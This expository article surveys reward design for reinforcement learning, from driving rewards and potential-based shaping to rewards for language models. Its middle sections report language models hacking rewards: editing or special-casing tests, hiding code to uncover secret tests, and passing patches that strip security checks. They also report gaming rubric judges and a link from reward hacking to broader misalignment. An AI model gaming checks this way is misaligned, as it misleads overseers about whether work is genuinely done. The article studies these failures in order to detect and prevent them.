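Knox and colleagues turned such problems into eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

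| Check | Question | Published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for means, without any guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 paid for means; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Does it agree with people about which of two drives is better? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before staying parked is better? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
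| Loopholes | Does the trained agent show bad habits that the reward encourages? | No blatant cases; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing aims | Does it leave out an outcome that people care about? | Not counted |
| Redundant aims | Does it count one outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent learned well? | Yes, for all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
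| Incomplete description | Does the paper fully state the reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length? | 9 of 10 did not |

The second check needs only arithmetic. Under Chen's reward, with a 125-metre route and a 50-second limit, a car that drives at 5 metres per second and crashes halfway has driven for 125 steps. It gains 625 for speed and loses 12.5 for time, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane, for a total of 601.5. A parked car scores −50, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

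The crash also scores higher than a safe trip that is too slow. At 1 metre per second, the car gets 0.9 per step and has 450 when time runs out, having covered 50 metres without an accident. At 2.5 metres per second, it arrives just in time with 1,200, which is more than the crash scores. Up to 5 metres per second, the speed term adds 10 per metre, so a crash at the halfway point scores higher than any safe 50-second drive of less than about 65 metres.

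The third check applies to rewards that pass the second. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross a junction, and their reward gives about 0.8 for crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for crashing on the way. Driving and waiting are equally good if the probability p of a safe crossing satisfies

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. The strictest of the nine rewards tolerated about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

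These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and they ignore discounting. One of the nine comes from a racing game, where real-world safety hardly applies. But the failures are so large that different assumptions probably wouldn't reverse them. The checks are harder to use for finding loopholes nobody has thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards and judged it impractical to search for unintended incentives by hand because driving is so complex.

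### Trial and error

Most designers find faults by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. The method catches blatant exploits, which may be why the driving papers report none. It is less likely to catch subtle exploits, and it can miss those that appear late in training, because designers probably train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agent, whose true reward fell only late in training, would have passed a short trial.

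Booth and colleagues tested how well experienced people design rewards by giving 30 of them an hour with the food-and-water world. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the people who trained the ten best agents received a cash bonus. The true measure of performance was the number of steps the agent spent fed. A reward counted as valid if its best policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under that measure.

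With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid for every layout, so 53 percent of the participants had failed to specify the task. The likely cause is that most (83 percent) rated how good each state was, like the participant whose agent would drink forever, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants rewarded something besides eating, although every available algorithm could learn from the count of fed steps alone.

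The second finding is that rewards can overfit, working well only with the algorithm used to tune them. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For 107 rewards written by participants, correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents stayed fed for about 232,000 steps under one algorithm and 107 steps under another, and repeated runs confirmed a large difference.

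These scores cover the whole of training, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a faulty reward. Booth and colleagues also report that 68 percent of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted their rewards, but the criterion was lenient. A participant counted as overfitting if another reward they had tried did better with any one of three standard algorithms, by an average of four fed steps per 200-step episode. The study used only one small grid world.

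Success with one algorithm is weak evidence that a reward is sound. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that helps the agent learn and can change freely. An exploit of the second reward then shows up as a low score on the first.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The participants' rewards often worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. Inverse reward design, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes that designers make this kind of mistake. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and has the agent act cautiously elsewhere.

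In one example, a robot must reach a target, preferably along dirt paths and not over grass. Its designer never thought about lava, so the reward gives lava no penalty, and a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through the lava.

The method starts with many candidates for the true reward, each with different weights for dirt, grass, lava and the target. For each candidate, it asks how likely the designer would have been to write the reward she actually wrote. The assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world:

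P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training world, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate.

A candidate reward function that favors grass becomes improbable, because a designer who wanted the robot on grass would have written a different one. But the training world has no lava, so two candidates that differ only in their lava weight give the same V for every reward she could have written. Her choice therefore leaves the agent as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before.

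The agent then plans cautiously, for example by judging each route by the worst of several plausible rewards. Suppose a direct route crosses five squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. Each dirt square gives a reward of −1, and the plausible rewards for lava are 0, −10 and −100. The worst-case total is −105 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. Likewise, the agent cannot tell which of the two disagreeing sensors the designer meant, so it goes to a square that both identify as the target.

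Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their agents substantially outperformed agents that took the reward literally. Their agents avoided lava even when the designer had built no detector for it and they had to work from raw observations. These tests used grid worlds, and larger problems are much harder to compute. Turning the likelihood into a proper probability requires comparing the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. The paper uses approximations, one of which treats the behaviour under the written reward as if an expert had demonstrated it.

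Inverse reward design also fails if the written reward already produces the wrong behavior in the training environment. The boat trained on the course that contained the lagoon, so the method would have treated the circling as evidence that OpenAI wanted circling. Five of Booth's 30 participants made this kind of mistake, writing rewards that were invalid even in the easiest layout. The agent must also know which situations the designer considered, and designers rarely record them.

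An agent that is cautious about everything unfamiliar will avoid a new paved road as readily as lava. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a remedy in which the system asks a person about the states it is most uncertain about. This reduces needless caution, but someone must be available to answer. Another limitation is that the written reward must be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, although *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take any form for which inference is feasible.

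### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as program code, which lets a computer do much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (2023) gives a model a description of the task and the source code of the environment. The model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains an agent on each and scores the agents with a separate measure of success. The model then receives a summary of the best program's results and writes another batch. This takes several rounds because the first programs may not run or may train the agent poorly. The system keeps the best program from all the rounds.

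People still have to supply the measure of success, and if it is faulty, the search will select rewards that exploit it. Booth's overfitting result is also a concern, because the search picks whatever reward works best with one learning algorithm and one length of training.

Wang and colleagues studied why generated rewards fail by having the model Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for nine grid games and four simulated robot tasks. The two common faults were small repeated rewards that outweighed the reward for finishing, as with the circling agent, and errors about the environment, such as confusing the codes for different actions. In the refined version of the method, an agent trains briefly on the reward, a program checks for warning signs, and the model can revise its code up to three times. For instance, a high reward with a success rate below 20 percent triggers a warning about reward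 hacking.

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the grid games, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No added reward | One attempt by the model | Refined by the model | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

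Refinement made a large difference in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, which have clear intermediate steps. In LavaGap and FourRooms, adding no reward worked best.

The gains in the table overstate the value of the diagnosis, because the refined version also received a list of common faults to avoid. With that list and the training results but no specific warnings, the model still reached 87.6 percent in DoorKey and 70.7 percent in KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues then gave the one-attempt version the same list and a full description of the environment, and repeated the comparison with three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5. Refinement changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points across six comparisons, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 91.1 percent of the time in DoorKey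 and 84.2 percent in KeyCorridor.

The automatic warnings were unreliable too. In a small three-run test, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because the warning had been prompting the model to revise rewards that were working. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. It therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. For the hopping robot, training on the environment's own reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the model's refined reward over the same total number of episodes.

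## How are rewards designed from the start for language models?

For a robot or a game, the designer can compute the reward from positions, speeds and scores in a simulator. A written answer has no such quantities, so the designer has to choose what will judge the text. The table compares the three main designs.

| Design | What it measures | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | How strongly people, or a model standing in for them, would prefer the answer | Write in ways that the network or the people overrate |
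| Verifiable reward | Whether the final answer matches the known one, or the program passes its tests | Pass the check without doing the task |
| Rubric | How many items on a written list the answer meets, in the opinion of another model | Appear to meet the items, or neglect whatever the list leaves out |

### Why developers moved to fixed checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that learned without any reward model. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of two fixed checks, one for a correct result and one for format, mainly whether the reasoning was between set tags.

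DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen that policies could exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. With fixed checks alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

DeepSeek still needed a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and it kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek mainly restricted preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to hacking. Other developers transform a reward model's scores or reward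 single steps of reasoning. DeepSeek also wrote that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This is true in one sense, since a wrong number fails the check however confidently the response presents it. But a policy can still exploit any difference between passing the check and doing the task.

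### What a fixed check misses

A program can pass its tests without solving the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such programs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Rajan asked a model to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. One patch applied the required security settings only to the exact file names that appeared in the test.

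Rajan found similar patches in a coding agent's training data. One patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. Another passed its tests even though it removed security checks from a login service.

In mathematics, a right answer can follow from invalid reasoning. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets full reward from a script that checks only the result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that outcome checks for mathematics and code can reward a correct decision but not the reason for it. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on tasks that require a general rule to explain a set of examples, models trained on fixed checks often list the label of each example instead.

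### How wrong answers can take over the reward

Suppose a model tries to solve programming tasks honestly in 98 percent of its attempts. In the other 2 percent it special-cases the tests, which means that it writes a program that returns whatever they expect and does nothing else. Its honest programs are right 40 percent of the time. The tests accept 90 percent of right programs and 5 percent of wrong ones, so an honest attempt passes with probability

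0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39

A program that special-cases the tests always passes them, even the faulty ones, but is always wrong. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each approach's frequency by its pass rate, then rescales the two frequencies to add up to 100 percent.

| Round | Attempts that special-case the tests | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right | Passing attempts that are wrong |
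|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 40% | 39% | 12% |
| After 2 | 12% | 46% | 35% | 31% |
| After 4 | 47% | 68% | 21% | 72% |
| After 6 | 85% | 91% | 6% | 94% |

Anyone watching only the pass rate would see steady progress. Tests that reject correct programs also add to the problem. Even if every honest program were correct, honest attempts would pass only 90 percent of the time, and special-casing would still grow by about 11 percent relative to them each round.

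Exploits spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet solve. DeepSeek's training method samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model in proportion to

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one of the 16 passes and it is an exploit, its advantage is about 3.9. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast GPU code, describes this problem. Its smaller models often copied or called the reference program they were supposed to improve on, and those answers were probably the only ones to earn any reward.

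Wrong programs that pass by accident behave differently. In the worked example, they always make up one in 13 of the honest attempts that pass, because the same honest approach produces both right and wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied this kind of error in real training. Small language models learned to solve 250 short Python tasks. Some earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing about a hundred generated tests per task.

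The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. Accidental passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The result is reassuring about weak tests that models pass only by accident, and it suggests that the more serious risk comes from approaches, such as special-casing, that pass more reliably than genuine attempts to solve the task.

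### How often models exploit tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured exploitation using programming tasks that models could not pass honestly. They altered the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected output or by adding a test that conflicted with another. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating.

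On the SWE-bench tasks with one altered output, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time. With conflicting tests, the rates were 54 percent for GPT-5, 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for OpenAI's o3. On simpler single-file problems with one altered output, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. The Claude models mostly edited the test files. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, including objects that compared equal to any value and functions that counted their own calls.

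These rates come from an extreme situation, and rates on ordinary tasks are lower. In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 solutions a trained model wrote for normal competition problems and found exploits in 8.6 percent, usually a copy of the sample inputs and outputs. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more exploitation on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but it had only nine ambiguous problems. It found no significant trend over time.

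With more recent models, exploitation can be hard to separate from ability. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

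Counting these attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

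All of these evaluations test finished models, so they don't show how much reward models got from exploits during training. Rajan's audit of training data comes closer to measuring this. Developers had trained a coding agent on patches that they kept because they passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes by running both, and 19.4 percent gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A reviewing model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the figure for a second training set was 5.4 percent. No person checked these judgements. A second model also reviewed the first set, and the share of patches that at least one of the two models judged wrong was 10.5 percent.

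### How often expert-written tests are faulty

SWE-bench takes its tests from the developers who fixed each bug, and three software engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, which is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

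In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct program without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

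A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On another task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled it from the project's release notes. If developers used tests like these as a reward, training would favour remembering the solution over working it out.

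OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice after a second audit estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers confirmed 249. Some broken tasks passed incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents' review for 4.1 percent. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones.

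Both benchmarks are used for evaluation, not as training rewards. But R2E-Gym, one of the two training sets Rajan audited, also takes its tasks from real changes to open-source projects. There is little reason to expect that developers check training tests more carefully than those in a prominent benchmark.

### What rubrics reward

Rubrics extend training to questions that have no single right answer. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each item has a weight, and a judge (another language model) decides whether the answer meets it:

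reward = (weight of wanted items present + weight of unwanted items absent) / total weight

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for mentioning a drug interaction and 2 for not inventing a dose. An answer that misses only the drug interaction scores 7 out of 10.

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, it wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical items and 19.8 percent of the science items, judged against the verdicts of a panel of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, a better but more expensive judge, wrongly credited about 5 percent in each field.

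Training made the gap much larger. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of a policy's newly satisfied items that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the reward from its own judge kept rising.

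*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation, and a judge that could give such answers high scores.

Better judging doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

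*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in clinical consultation, where judges from two model families preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric. But judges from both families preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. These judges are also models, so they may share some of the training judge's blind spots.

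### Hidden tests and isolated graders

A model can't special-case tests that it can't see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on their SWE-bench tasks, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Hiding them also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because the models could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, but it didn't stop special-casing.

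*X-Coder* gives similar evidence from ordinary problems, where models could see a few sample cases but not the full tests. Of the 60 solutions that contained an exploit, 59 failed every hidden test. The other passed because it also contained a correct program. But hidden tests are only as secure as the software around them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to uncover them showed. An incomplete program can also pass if the tests are too weak.

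An isolated grader runs the tests in a separate environment that the model can't read or alter. There is little evidence that isolation works by itself. Rajan cites a project that reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. But the project both isolated the grader and had one model look for exploits while another repaired them, so either measure could explain the improvement.

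Letting a model stop and report that a task is faulty can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the single-file problems, from 92 percent under the loosest instructions to 1 percent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. These experiments used models that were already trained, so they don't show what would happen if training rewarded such reports. A model might then learn to report faults in tasks that are merely difficult.

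### Several checks and required items

A second check helps if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose each of two checks wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of bad answers pass both, but if they make the same errors, the second check adds nothing.

In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which misled the judge into accepting them. The exploit disappeared in later experiments after the researchers added a check on output style. Two judges that evaluate answers in the same way offer less protection. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge made about seven times as many errors as their strong one, but both made the same types of errors in nearly the same proportions.

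A required item is one that an answer must meet to earn any reward. In the medical example, an answer that invents a dose but meets every other item scores 8 out of 10. If avoiding invented doses is required, it scores zero. *Kevin* used such a rule for its graphics code. Larger models had been rewriting the simple parts of a program and leaving the slow part to PyTorch, a software library, so the researchers gave no reward to any answer that used the library's ready-made operations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces the harm in its clinical experiment to adding up the item scores, which lets a policy make up for a serious failure by meeting easier items.

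A required item puts more weight on a single judgement, so an error there affects the reward more. Separate requirements are safer than a combined one, because about a third of the judges' errors in Mahmoud's experiments came from items that asked for two things, where the judge accepted a response that met only one.

Designers can also vary the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the policy never trains on the same list for long. To check for hacking, it regularly scores the answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores keeps widening during training, that is a sign of hacking, because a judge that is merely too generous would raise its scores by a constant amount. A penalty from a model that reads transcripts for signs of cheating becomes part of the reward,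 so a policy can learn to exploit it too.

### Auditing an environment before training

DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests for its competition problems. The developers discarded any test that failed a submission known to be correct. From the rest, they selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions, to guard against rewarding programs that don't work.

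A small audit before training can also show which tasks are likely to reward wrong solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with more of these solutions later gave more reward to programs that failed the larger set, with a correlation of 0.80. The audit doesn't show how much harm the rewarded errors will do, and it covers only mistakes that the untrained model already makes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches more widely by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it unusual inputs to find faults.

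A stronger attacker can exploit many more tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dishonest patches, Rajan found that 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a wrong one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8 percent. An environment that passes an audit by today's model may therefore still be exploitable by the model that developers are about to train on it.

Repairs need checking too. Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block the exploits, and 61.9 percent of them failed on the correct fix. Using those tests as a reward would have penalized correct answers. A judge that assessed the repairs by reading them reported that seven of the exploitable tasks had been fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. When Rajan kept only tests that passed on the correct fix and failed on the wrong one, the method produced a usable test for 290 of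 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

For rubrics, *RubricArmor* (2026) also makes repairs before training. An audit can continue during training too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a correction and gives conditions under which it reduces hacking while improving correctness. The correction uses true labels for a sample of the model's answers, so someone has to determine which of those answers are right.

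### When exploitable environments stay in use

Leaving an exploit in place can affect more than the task where the model learned it. Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Rajan and Zhang both describe the finding as showing that a model that learns to hack its coding environments can become misaligned more broadly, behaving badly in situations unrelated to those tasks.

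Other experiments found similar but narrower effects. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a number puzzle also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems, though less often on the harder set. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models different beliefs about what a grader rewards. Two models trained to hack rewards changed their behaviour to suit the grader much more than the original models did, including on ethical dilemmas.

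The wider effect on a model's behaviour may depend on whether it has learned to cheat or has only made mistakes that happened to pass. The rewarded errors in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang did not test whether they affected behaviour elsewhere. If the distinction matters, developers should prioritise closing exploits that involve deliberate cheating, such as editing tests or recognising them, even where these earn less reward than accidental errors.

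## When does shaping leave the best policies unchanged?

People usually shape a reward to speed up learning, but the extra reward can change which policy is best, as it did for the bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of added reward that never has this effect. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that scores how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

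F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. They proved that any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This holds for any choice of potentials. A designer could pick them at random and the best policies would stay the same, although the agent might take longer to find them. (According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, last updated in 2025, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

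### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) for entering s₁ and loses the same amount for leaving it. The terms for s₂ also cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). A sum whose middle terms cancel like this is called a telescoping sum.

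If the agent carries on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. This leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(start)

for every policy. Chance makes no difference, because the terms cancel on every path the agent might take and therefore also on average. Subtracting the same number from every return can't change which return is highest. It doesn't change the gaps between them either, so a policy that was 2 short of the best is still 2 short.

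Individual shaping rewards don't have to be zero. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, but every other policy that starts in that state also gets 10 from the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can include positive shaping rewards, but looping can't give a policy an advantage it didn't already have.

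The original proof, which Klassen sets out, works one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging shows that Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the same equation for the shaped reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

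### The corridor with potentials

In Klassen's corridor of four positions, each step gives a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step right and no discounting, pacing back and forth gives a net reward of 1 per cycle. An alternative is to replace the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 0 for the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Added reward | Shaped reward |
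|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Step left | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Step right and back | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Last step into the goal | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Whole direct route | 97 | 0 | 97 |

Pacing now loses 2 per cycle, as it did without shaping. The −9 on the last step cancels the 9 that the agent collected on the way. If the agent starts in the third position instead, its return is 99 without shaping and 2 + 91 = 93 with it. The difference is 6, the potential of that position.

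The −9 would not change the best policy even if it made the reward for the last step negative. Suppose entering the goal gives a reward of only 5, so the last step has a shaped reward of 5 − 9 = −4, the same as a step left. An agent that steps left must still come back and enter the goal, for a total of −4 + 2 − 4 = −6. Entering the goal at once gives −4, which is better by 2. The difference is the same under the original reward, where the totals are 3 and 5.

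Without discounting, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, but an agent that paces forever never does. This causes no problem in the corridor because the potentials can add at most 9 to a pacing agent's return, while its total step penalty grows without limit.

### When other added rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward for moving between states that isn't based on potentials may change the best policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of the environment and its rewards.) A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves therefore can't rely on any other form of shaping. People sometimes take this to mean that all safe shaping must use potentials, but a designer who knows more about the environment may be able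 to rely on another form.

In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 1.5 for each step right is safe, although no potentials would produce it. Stepping right and then back loses 0.5, so the direct route is still best. But suppose the corridor also has a chute from the fourth position back to the first, which costs 1 to take, like any other step. Three steps to the right earn 1.5 after step costs, and the chute costs 1, so the agent gains 0.5 on every lap and has no reason to finish. With the potentials from the table, the chute would cost a further 9 and the lap would lose 4, as it does without shaping.

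*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potentials to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained and lost the same amount of height, whichever path they took. According to *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 converse relied on an assumption about the environment's possible transitions, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse with weaker assumptions.

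Bahrpeyma reviews several methods that leave the best policies unchanged under extra conditions. Generalized Reward Matching works in tasks with episodes and allows any bonus, as long as later penalties cancel its discounted value before the episode ends. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 at the first step requires a penalty of about 2.87 ten steps later. Another method corrects a bonus whenever it would make a worse action look best according to the agent's own value estimates. This method works without episodes, but training must settle on a stable policy.

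### Shaping as a first guess

Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates of Q, with one entry for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm called Q-learning calculates an error

error = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − (current estimate)

and adjusts the current estimate by a fraction of it. The table needs starting values, which are often zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting values and leaving the reward alone.

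On the step from the second position in the corridor to the third, a learner with shaping and a table of zeros calculates an error of −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2. A learner without shaping, whose table starts at the potentials, calculates −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. Both therefore change their estimates by the same amount. If they continue to have the same experiences, their tables will always differ by Φ(s).

This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it has no effect on an agent that chooses by comparing the estimates. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions do this, including the rule of always taking the action with the highest estimate and the variant that occasionally takes a random action instead. The proof also extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next instead of the highest estimate.

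Shaping therefore helps by providing a better first guess. The influence of that guess fades because Q-learning can reach the correct values from any starting table, given enough experience and a suitable schedule for the size of its adjustments. For small problems that use a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly instead of using shaping rewards.

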